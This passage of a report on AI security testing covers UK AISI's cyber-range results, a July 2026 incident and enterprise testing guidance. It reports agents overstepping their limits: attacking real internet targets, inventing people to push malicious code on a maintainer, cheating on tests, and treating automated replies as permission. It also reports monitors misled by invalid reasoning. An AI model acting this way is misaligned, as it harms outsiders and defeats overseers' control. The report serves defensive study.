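The Windows protections were off because they did not work well with the range's virtual machines. The router error let the agents pass off their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the computers that face the outside world. UK AISI acknowledged that the agents had in effect started from "assumed compromise", though without a login.

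The test therefore shows little about how an agent would get in from the internet. This is a gap, but many intruders begin with a stolen password or an infected laptop, so companies often hire testers to start inside the network. UK AISI plans to test attacks from outside and from inside in the next version.

The absence of human defenders is harder to allow for. Suppose an intruder's agent starts work at six on a Friday evening in a company where nobody reads alerts until Monday. At the median speeds, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish on Saturday morning and GPT-6 Astra on Sunday afternoon. A security team working around the clock would have many hours to notice the attack. Nobody knows whether it would, because the agents had no security team to hide from, and an agent trying to stay hidden might work differently or more slowly.

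Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). He added that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

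That reading seems fair. A company with old systems and nobody watching its alerts has good reason to worry about an agent that gets inside. It is still unclear whether a company with a good security team should worry as well, and a range with active defenders would be the obvious way to study this.

### How soon open models catch up

An attacker who wants to use GPT-6.2 Astra must first get past OpenAI's safeguards, which UK AISI had switched off for the test. Open-weight models don't have this obstacle, so it matters how soon they reach the same abilities.

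In July 2026, UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In the spring, CAISI had estimated a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two institutes' estimates could differ because they used different tasks or comparison models.

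Haigh used a slightly shorter lag of four to six months and expected open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. With UK AISI's range of four to seven months, counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in early September 2026, they would arrive between January and April 2027. This assumes that a lag measured on earlier models and other tasks also holds for long attacks like Zero Energy, and nobody has shown that it does. But a company that needs a year to replace its old systems can't count on the lag lasting that long.

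### A test that reached real people

UK AISI knew before its July incident that agents break test rules. On 21 July it reported that every model it had tested on cyber tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). It defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

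Four days later, the institute began a routine comparison of an old range with a new one. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the comparison's 122 runs, which involved seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

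In the most serious case, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

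UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

The share of runs is a poor estimate of how often a model would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent carried out most of the actions in a single sustained effort. It left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol also used a login token that another company's agent had left behind, according to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026).

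No agent broke out of its test environment. UK AISI had connected the environment to the internet so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block such activity. It told the agents which simulated networks they were allowed to attack and listed several systems they were not, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet.

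The agents arguably broke no explicit rule, because UK AISI had not thought it necessary to tell models trained to behave well to leave strangers alone. This is a stronger criticism of the test than a defence of the agents, since a human contractor hired to attack three simulated networks would not need to be told. UK AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved.

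The institute had also made some tasks harder than it intended. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the task's limits as the only way to succeed. But some agents went beyond the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, but nobody had been watching the agents' actions as they happened.

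### Did the agent know its target was real?

In August, UK AISI could not say whether the agent had believed it was attacking a real person or a character in a simulation. A model that mistakes a real person for part of the test needs better information, but that will not help if the model knows the person is real and attacks anyway.

A follow-up study in October tried to separate these explanations, The Indian Express (2026) reported. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had supposedly done so far, and either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. They also asked the model whether the target was real, and read the reasoning it wrote before acting.

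When asked, the model agreed that the attack would be harmful, but it carried it out when allowed to continue. Evidence that the target was real did not reduce the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 often justified itself by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never wrongly concluded that a target was real. An agent that was simply confused should sometimes make both mistakes. UK AISI called this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue its task. Mythos 5 did this more often than Anthropic's less capable models.

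The one-sided errors are good evidence against honest confusion, but they do not show what caused the behaviour. UK AISI noted that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish why it acted as it did. The study covered only cyber evaluations, and the model may have noticed that the researchers were testing it.

Anthropic did its own analysis and replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. It also acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. Both statements could be true, since a company can run several monitors. But a monitor that relies on an agent's explanations can be misled when those explanations are wrong. The alert that exposed the July incident came from network traffic, so it did not depend on the agent's reasoning.

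Anthropic agreed that the failures mattered beyond cyber security, because they concerned how its model behaves in evaluations generally.

### The same behaviour in a simulation

UK AISI also used lessons from such incidents to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time entirely inside a simulation. It tested whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install, even though the task did not call for one. UK AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

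Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. When UK AISI gave Astra stricter instructions that limited it to a list of local systems, it still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so clearer limits seem to reduce the behaviour but not end it.

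Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A model that asks before attacking is easier to control, as long as a person answers the request.

These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier description of Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based that claim on its own, broader set of tests, so Astra could behave better in most situations and worse in this one. The rates also count only completed attacks, not failed attempts, so part of the rise from zero to 29.2% may come from greater skill. But skill does not explain why Astra attacked targets that its instructions had excluded.

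According to UK AISI, the main limitation is that a model may act differently when it detects signs of a simulation. Astra might have attacked because it appeared that nobody could get hurt. The October study makes that explanation less likely, since evidence of a real target did not stop Mythos 5, and other models, including Astra, showed similar behaviour in a range of scenarios. UK AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt such an attack outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks.

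### Containing the next test

When UK AISI discovered the July incident, it stopped all related evaluations, isolated the machines and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It notified GitHub, which hosts the targeted project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. The institute also began searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour and arranged an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

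Both developers also reconsidered their outside testing. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of tests, when it allows internet access and reduced safeguards, and who must be told when something goes wrong. It also had to consider a second case, from tests by the security company Irregular. A model had been told it was offline, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

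Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks after three incidents of its own. It resumed them by the end of August with a new filter, described in CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The filter would suit a case like Irregular's better than one like UK AISI's, where the internet access was intentional.

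UK AISI's own plans, announced in August, dealt more directly with what had gone wrong:

- Testers must justify internet access for each evaluation, and network controls limit what an agent can reach.
- Monitoring follows each test as it runs and can block actions outside its scope.
- Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and limit the possible damage in advance.
- Extra checks confirm that an agent can solve the task by the intended route.

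On 1 October, UK AISI announced that it had changed the security of its evaluations and discussed the remaining work in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*. Later that month, the government asked the institute, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport to develop ways to contain incidents involving agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

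Zero Energy included two of the planned changes. The Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare reported in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (2026) that UK AISI ran it with the internet off and separately monitored the agents' actions to keep them within the test. The router error shows that even a range that took five months to build can contain a mistake that agents will find and use. Because the range had no outside connection, the mistake made the result less accurate but put no one outside the test at risk.

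## What an enterprise can use and what it must test itself

The institutes mostly test leading models, and sometimes a developer's own product. By December 2025, UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 models, most of them general-purpose language models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A company that deploys one of these models adds its own data, permissions, connected tools and staff, and no institute has tested that combination. The UK government described the evaluations as "controlled tests, not real-world use". Each deployer therefore has to work out which findings still hold in its own system.

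### Which findings carry over

Findings that an attack is possible are the most likely to apply to a company's own systems. Participants in the public competition on agents hijacked every model, so a company should assume that its own agent will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. The company can also reuse the testing methods, such as writing new attacks for its own system and checking that the agent still does its job.

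Enterprises can also use UK AISI's basic security advice, which helps whichever model an attacker uses. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, the institute urged organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

Other findings carry over only under certain conditions, or not at all.

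| Finding | Does it carry over? | What the deployer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Every model in the competition could be hijacked | Yes | What a hijacked agent could do in its own system |
| One model resists hijacking better than another | With conditions | Whether it will use the same version and filters for similar work |
| Experts needed a certain number of hours to jailbreak a model | With conditions | Whether its product keeps the same safeguards |
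| An agent took over a simulated network | With conditions | How its own network and security team compare with the simulation |
| A certain percentage of attacks hijacked a model | No | The rate for its own agent |
| Testers found no flaw in the software around a model | No | The software it has connected itself |

Attack success rates do not carry over from one deployment to another because they depend on the whole system. Suppose testers get a model to email a file to an outsider in 2% of attempts. At a company whose mail server blocks attachments to unknown addresses, the same attack would almost never work. At another company, the agent might read calendar invitations, a route the testers never tried, and the rate could be much higher. Neither company can calculate its own rate from the 2%. A ranking of models by their resistance to attack is more likely to hold, but a company running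 a lower-ranked model with tight permissions may still be safer than one running a higher-ranked model with access to everything.

### A test is not a seal of approval

Raconteur, a British business magazine, wrote that UK AISI can provide a "trusted vendor" stamp for models. The magazine compared the institute to a body that sets safety standards for power tools and pointed out that a buyer who drills into a live cable is still responsible for the result.

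The magazine is right about the buyer's responsibility, but UK AISI issues no such stamp. A developer can truthfully say that the institute tested its model, whatever the testers found. The comparison with power tools also fails because a safety mark on a drill means that the drill met a written standard, whereas the institute's methods are not standardised and its findings are not binding, according to another Raconteur article.

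The buyer does learn from a test that skilled outsiders, often with unusual access, looked for flaws and that the developer had a chance to fix them. This is an advantage over a model that nobody independent has examined. The buyer still needs to know what the testers found, preferably from the institute's own account, because summaries tend to omit the conditions. For example, MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, wrote that breaking into models took testers 40 times longer than two years earlier. But the comparison covered only two systems and one kind of misuse, so someone choosing an email agent could learn almost nothing from it.

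### Choosing a supplier

Suppose a chain of estate agents with 300 staff wants an AI agent to read and answer enquiries and book viewings. Strangers write to the company all day, and its files contain buyers' offers, sellers' holiday dates and the bank details for deposits. A rival buyer would want to see the offers, a burglar would want the holiday dates, and a fraudster would want to replace the bank details with his own.

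The company plans to buy the agent from a software firm that builds it on a developer's model. Results from the institutes and the competition can help it rule out models that are easy to hijack. It then needs to ask the supplier some questions:

- Which version of the model does the product use, and which filters are on?
- Who has attacked the whole product, how many attempts did they make, and what did they find?
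- How much notice will customers get before the model changes?
- Will the supplier tell customers about flaws it has already repaired?
- Which logs can customers see and keep?

The answers belong in the contract. The NCSC also advises organisations to review suppliers' security and AI assurance policies and to know which software and cloud services they depend on, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), only 15% of British businesses, and 48% of large ones, said they reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers.

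Suppliers often answer security questions with audit reports and certificates. These documents are useful, but they answer different questions from a hijacking test.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | What hired attackers could break within an agreed scope and time | Hijacking, unless the scope includes it |
| SOC 2 report | An independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, either on one date or over a period | Whether the model obeys hostile text |
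| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The company has a system for managing information security that meets the standard | How well any particular product resists attack |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a system for managing its AI, including its risks | The same |
| OWASP lists | Common weaknesses that developers and testers should consider | Whether this product has them |
| MITRE ATLAS | Known techniques for attacking AI systems | Whether they work here |

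A supplier can hold both certificates and a clean SOC 2 report, all obtained honestly, and still sell an agent that follows instructions in hostile emails. An auditor may check that the supplier assesses its risks every year and records its decisions. A supplier that has assessed prompt injection and accepted the risk may pass that check. The company should also read the scope, because a certificate for the supplier's head office and billing system may not cover the agent.

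*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by one part of it. It proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers and places the best current practice at the lowest. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. Several co-authors belong to organisations that test or audit AI and that might benefit from greater demand for audits. Even so, a buyer can usefully ask of any audit how much the auditors checked for themselves rather than taking the company's word.

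OWASP, a software security non-profit, and MITRE, an American research non-profit, publish their lists for anyone to use. The lists help testers plan by reminding them of attacks they might have forgotten. The lists do not certify products, so a supplier's claim that its product "follows OWASP" is only a statement of intent until the supplier shows test results.

The lists also have gaps. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) judged that ATLAS did not cover systems with several agents and tools, and that OWASP covered them partly. They gave full marks in all seven categories only to Cisco's own framework, and Cisco sells security products. Even a complete list could not show the estate agents that their calendar notes contain sellers' holiday dates.

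### Limiting permissions

An enterprise's most valuable decision, made before any testing, is how much access to give an agent. A hijacked agent can use whatever access it has, as the US centre's attack on ChatGPT Agent showed. Institutes can show that hijacking happens, but the remedy is least privilege, an old rule of computer security under which each account gets only the access its work requires.

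A common precaution is to stop an agent from writing to unknown addresses. The estate agents can't do that, because answering strangers is the agent's job. An attacker who sends an enquiry will get a reply, and a hijacked agent could put stolen information in it. The company therefore has to keep the valuable information away from the agent:

- The agent gets its own account and can open only the enquiries mailbox.
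- Offers go to a separate mailbox that it cannot read.
- It can see which viewing times are free, but not the notes that explain why.
- It can reply only to the person who wrote.
- The mail server blocks any message from the agent that contains a bank account number.

The model does not enforce any of these limits, so they hold even if it follows every hostile instruction it reads. They also make the agent less useful. If a buyer asks whether anyone has made a higher offer, for example, the agent must pass the question to a person. A few weeks of serving honest customers well does not justify giving the agent more access, because it is no evidence of how the agent would handle an attack.

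### Requiring approval

Some harmful actions remain possible. A buyer who wants a house could get the agent to cancel other people's viewings, because the agent needs access to the calendar to do its work. The company can require an employee's approval before the agent cancels a booking at the request of anyone except the person who made it.

In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to attack. So the approval has to come from a person, and software outside the model should enforce it. In the estate agents' system, the calendar software should hold the cancellation until an employee clicks a button that the agent cannot access.

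The company should require human approval sparingly. If the agent sends 400 replies a day and an employee spends 20 seconds checking each one, the checks take more than two hours. People who approve hundreds of harmless messages also soon stop reading them. If only 15 actions a day need approval, checking them takes five minutes.

The employee should see the action, such as whose viewing the agent is about to cancel, and the email that led to it. The agent's explanation is not enough, because an agent that follows hidden instructions may also write a misleading explanation.

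### A test plan for the agent

The company now tests the whole system, with its permissions, filters and approvals in place. It uses a copy with invented customers and properties, because an attack that works on the real calendar would cancel real viewings. The testers first write down what counts as a successful attack:

- The agent reveals another customer's details.
- It cancels someone else's viewing without approval.
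- It sends a customer a false link or false payment instructions.
- It hides a genuine message from staff.

Next, the testers try public attacks and then write new ones for this agent, using email text, attachments and calendar invitations. Writing new attacks takes skill and time, but in the US centre's first test they hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet far more often than known ones did. The company may want to hire specialists for this work. According to *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, studies for the British government counted 66 AI security providers in 2025 and 111 in 2026.

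The testers choose their 30 best attacks and run each one ten times, resetting the mailbox and calendar between runs. The reset keeps the runs independent, unlike those in UK AISI's July incident.

Suppose none of the 300 runs succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, because an attack that rarely works may simply have failed each time. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

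(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this bound.

| Runs | Upper bound after no successes | Upper bound after one success |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

A bound of 1% may not be good enough against an attacker who can send hundreds of emails. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. If an action would ruin the company, removing the permission for it is usually cheaper and safer.

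The 1% also applies only to the average across the attacks tried. The company ran each attack ten times without a success, which gives an upper bound of 26% on that attack's success rate. An attack that works a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row, and an attacker who found it would have a 76% chance of success within five emails. The company should therefore run its most worrying attacks many more than ten times each, though extra runs can't measure the risk from attacks that nobody thought of.

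Now suppose that three runs succeed, all with the same calendar invitation. The overall success rate is 1%, but that invitation worked in three of its ten runs, and an attacker would send that one. The company should fix the weakness, perhaps by having the agent ignore the text of invitations from strangers. It should then write new versions of the attack, in case the fix blocks only the old wording, and run the full test again.

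The company should record how many times it has repeated the test. If attacks on an agent succeed 1% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that none will succeed in 300 runs. If the company makes ten repairs that have no effect and runs a new 300-run test after each, the chance that at least one test shows no successful attacks is about 40%.

The plan needs two further tests. The first gives the agent 100 ordinary enquiries to check that it still does its job. The second involves no attacker, but the easiest way to finish the task breaks a rule. For example, a customer asks for a viewing on Saturday, and the only way to fit it in is to move another customer's viewing. UK AISI's findings on unsanctioned actions are a good reason to include such tasks, but its rates come from cyber tests, so they do not predict how often an agent will break booking rules.

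### Running the tests with Inspect

The company could run this plan with Inspect, free software that UK AISI released in May 2024. UK AISI describes it as a toolkit for setting up structured, repeatable tests with several steps, scoring them, comparing models and keeping detailed logs.

A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset lists the cases. Here it would have 30 rows, each with an ordinary enquiry, a planted attack and the harmful outcome to look for. The solver carries out the task, and in this case it is the company's agent with its tools. The scorer checks whether the attack worked.

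Inspect runs each row of the dataset and can repeat it ten times. For each run, the company's test code sets up the simulated mailbox and calendar and gives the agent its task. The scorer then checks the outbox and calendar for the harmful outcome and ignores the agent's own report. The testers can read the log to see where a successful attack entered and which tool the agent used. They should also read some logs of failed attacks, in case a broken email tool caused the failures.

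Connecting the agent to Inspect takes some programming. A tester who runs Inspect only on the developer's model will not test the company's permissions, filters and approvals. If the supplier runs the agent on its own servers and offers no test version, the company may have to ask the supplier to run the test and hand over the logs.

Inspect comes with a collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations, covering subjects such as coding, reasoning and agentic tasks. These can help the company compare models before it buys, but none contains the company's own calendar or rules. Because the tests are public, some may also have been in a model's training data.

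UK AISI later published its Engineering Playbook, which describes the infrastructure around its evaluations, including how to run tests in isolation, keep records of calls to model providers, and host very large models. The estate agents would mainly need the advice on isolation. UK AISI also offers optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. This can save money, but the formula above assumes that the company chose the number of runs in advance.

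### Monitoring and responding

UK AISI's July incident went unnoticed for three days. After that and similar incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for "strong safeguards" and "real-time oversight" from the outset, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026).

For the estate agents, this means recording every email the AI agent reads and every action it takes, in a log it cannot change. They can set alerts for unusual behaviour, such as 20 cancellations in an hour. They can also add a fictitious property to the files and mention it nowhere else. If its address appears in an outgoing message, something has gone wrong, even if the AI agent gives a convincing explanation.

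When an alert arrives, someone must be able to disable the agent's account at once. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable, because a hijacked agent may not obey. The staff then save the logs, search every branch's mailbox for the same hostile email, restore the calendar and warn affected customers and the supplier. If the incident has put customers' personal data at risk, the company generally has 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner. The company also needs a way to answer enquiries without the agent, or managers will hesitate to switch it off.

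A company can rehearse all this in an afternoon. DSIT found that 76% of large businesses had a formal incident response plan, but only 25% of businesses overall. The planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten reporting deadlines, requiring essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The bill might cover an estate agent's IT provider, though not the estate agent itself.

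### Testing again after an update

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that every finding include the conditions under which it is valid and expire when those conditions no longer hold.

The estate agents can do the same on one page. Their result applies to the named model version, tools, permissions and filters they tested. If the supplier lets customers stay on one version, the company can test the next one before switching. A new model or tool calls for the full 300 runs and some new attacks. After a small change to the AI agent's instructions, 60 runs may be enough to catch a large increase in risk, though even if no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is still near 5%.

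Suppose no attacks succeeded in 300 runs against the old model, and four succeeded in 300 runs against the new one. If the two models were equally secure, there would be about a 6% chance that all four successes were against the new model, so the company cannot be sure that the new model is worse. It should still hold back the update, because up to four different attacks are now known to work against the new model.

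### The NCSC's advice of December 2026

The estate agents also have to defend the rest of their network, including against attackers who use AI. Peter Haigh set out the NCSC's advice in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (1 December 2026), published the same day as UK AISI's Zero Energy results.

Besides reviewing any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, he advised organisations, according to Help Net Security, to:

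- remove systems from the internet unless they need to be there, and keep a record of what is exposed and who owns it;
- repair vulnerabilities within hours, not days;
- monitor continuously, and prepare to isolate and recover systems;
- replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, update or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have broken into them;
- use passkeys where possible, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse their response.

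Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new but said it had become more urgent, Infosecurity Magazine reported. That is consistent with how attackers usually get in. The NCSC's annual report found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications, exploiting remote services, misusing valid accounts or sending phishing messages, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

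Fixing vulnerabilities within hours would be a big change for most companies. In the DSIT survey, only 34% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, though 73% of large businesses did. Updating very quickly also carries a risk, because a faulty update can stop a company's work. A company that cannot update everything within hours could start with its internet-facing systems.

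A review of the estate agents' risk assessment might change two entries and add a third. When the company wrote the old assessment, it may have assumed that an intruder needs weeks to move through the network, but the faster model in the Zero Energy test typically took less than a day. It may also have assumed that few criminals have the skill to attack a medium-sized chain. The old assessment won't include the new AI agent, which has its own account and reads messages from anyone. Haigh's advice is mainly about attackers who use AI, so a company that follows only his list could still overlook the agent.

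### How companies assess AI security in practice

In interviews between August and December 2025, DSIT found that 31% of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for managing AI's risks, which is about 7% of all businesses.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations surveyed had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that did so only once.

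The two surveys asked different people. DSIT used a representative sample of British businesses, most of which are very small, and its 24% includes companies that were only considering AI and had nothing yet to protect. The Forum surveyed 804 executives, academics and officials in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. People who answer a Forum survey on cyber security probably work for organisations that take it seriously. So DSIT's figure is the better guide to ordinary British companies, while the Forum's may be closer to practice in large international ones.

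Cisco's own research, which Chang and colleagues cite, found that 29% of companies considered themselves fully equipped against AI threats. This figure measures confidence, which may have little to do with how well their systems would withstand an attack.

None of these figures shows how many companies have tested their own agents by attacking them. A "process" could mean testing an agent with 300 hostile emails or having the supplier fill in a form. Few companies seem to get security advice directly from the government. When DSIT asked businesses where they looked for information on cyber security, 1% named the NCSC, while 27% named outside consultants or IT providers. For many companies, the quality of an AI security assessment will depend on whether those advisers know how to test an agent.

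## From test results to guidance and formal standards

An adviser who tests a client's AI agent has to decide what to attack, how many times to try, and what result is good enough. Testers mostly decide these things on their own. Institutes, government agencies and standards bodies are trying to agree on common answers, some of which may end up in contracts and laws.

### How a finding becomes a rule

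Suppose an institute discovers that office agents often obey instructions hidden in calendar invitations. At first, this is only a finding about a few models. Others can repeat the test once the testers write down the tasks, attacks, number of attempts and scoring rules. An agency might then issue guidance advising companies to test their agents with such invitations, and a standards body might turn the advice into a requirement. Even then, the requirement binds a company only if a law refers to it or the company signs a contract that does.

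| Stage | Who decides | The institute's part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The testers, within limits agreed with the developer | Does the work |
| Repeatable method | Other testers, by adopting or ignoring it | Publishes methods and tools such as Inspect |
| Guidance | The agency that issues it, usually after public comment | Writes it or advises the agency |
| Formal standard | Members of a standards body, sometimes with a vote of national bodies | Contributes alongside companies and other agencies |
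| Contract | Buyer and seller | None |
| Law | The legislature, often with a regulator filling in details | Advises |

The stages do not always come in this order. A legislature can require outside testing before anyone has agreed how to do it, and a buyer can write a draft guideline into a contract.

UK AISI's description of its research lists turning findings into best practices, standards and protocols as one of its tasks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that such institutes are well suited to this because they combine technical staff, a mandate to work abroad and the authority of a government body. The paper compares three groups that could do the work: the governments that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, those governments plus China, and all countries. A wider group would give a standard more reach, but its members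 would probably find it harder to share details of attacks.

In a standards body, an institute has to persuade companies that may have to pay for whatever the members agree on, because its technical skill does not give it a deciding vote.

### The British and European route

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not UK AISI, led Britain's main contribution to formal standards on AI security. It worked with the NCSC, which had published guidelines on secure AI development with CISA and other foreign agencies in 2023. After a public consultation, the department issued its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025.

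The code has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from its design to the disposal of its data. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, the organisation that runs a system "shall" test it before deployment and "should" use independent testers. Developers and operators "shall" also limit a system's permissions to what it needs. The estate agents in the earlier example would meet this requirement by not giving their AI agent access to buyers' offers.

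The government then took the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, one of Europe's three recognised standards bodies. ETSI's members include companies, universities and government agencies from many countries. Its committee on securing AI produced three documents from the British material:

- TS 104 223, a technical specification of April 2025, sets out the 13 principles as baseline requirements.
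- TR 104 128, a technical report published soon afterwards, explains how to meet them and adds no requirements of its own.
- EN 304 223, announced in January 2026, turns the baseline into a European Standard.

A technical specification and a European Standard differ mainly in how they are approved. An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification itself, but national standards organisations, such as BSI in Britain, vote on a European Standard. EN 304 223 is therefore a formal standard in the fullest sense, though it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

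The code went from consultation to European Standard in less than two years, which is fast for this kind of work. One likely reason is that the text requires companies to test but does not specify how. It sets no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of attempts. A supplier could therefore claim to meet the standard after 3,000 attempts with newly written attacks or after 30 attempts with old ones, so a buyer would need to ask what testing was done.

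### The American route

In the United States, different parts of NIST write most of the documents. The US centre works mainly on evaluating models and agents. The Information Technology Laboratory writes most of NIST's general cyber security guidance, which companies and federal agencies have used for decades.

| Work | Led by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, on managing misuse risk | The centre | Second public draft, January 2025 |
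| NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests | The centre | Draft for public comment, early 2026 |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | The centre | Programme launched in February 2026, not a document |
| Control overlays for securing AI systems | The laboratory | Concept paper, August 2025, with drafts to follow |
| Cyber AI Profile | The laboratory | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| SP 800-61 Revision 3, on incident response | The laboratory | Final guidance, 2025 |

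None of these is a formal standard as defined here. The centre's agent initiative comes closest in its aims, which are to help industry develop standards for agents, support open protocols that let agents work together, and promote research on agent security and identity. But a company cannot comply with a programme, so a buyer learns very little from a supplier's claim that it "follows" the initiative.

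The laboratory's control overlays may have more practical effect, at least in government. They adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. For instance, one control requires least privilege, and an overlay can explain how to apply it to an agent that acts with an employee's permissions. Federal agencies already have to use the catalogue, so they could use contracts to apply an overlay to their suppliers without a new law.

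The Cyber AI Profile is broader. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing cyber risk, to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It helps managers decide what to work on but is not a test plan.

NIST also runs evaluations that are separate from the centre's security tests. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the evaluation supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas.

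Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, argued that many of the practices in the centre's draft guidance, AI 800-1, were "aspirational rather than actionable". NIST had acknowledged gaps in the science of measuring misuse risk but, in their view, had not adjusted its recommendations accordingly. They wanted it to mark the practices that depend on future research. The suggestion is sensible, though the association's members would benefit from lighter expectations. If those practices were marked, a company could tell which advice it can follow today, and a court would be less likely to blame it for failing to do something nobody yet knows how to do.

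### What the network agreed in July 2026

The international network of institutes (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, the outside firms and researchers that test models for governments and businesses. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers to existing questions.

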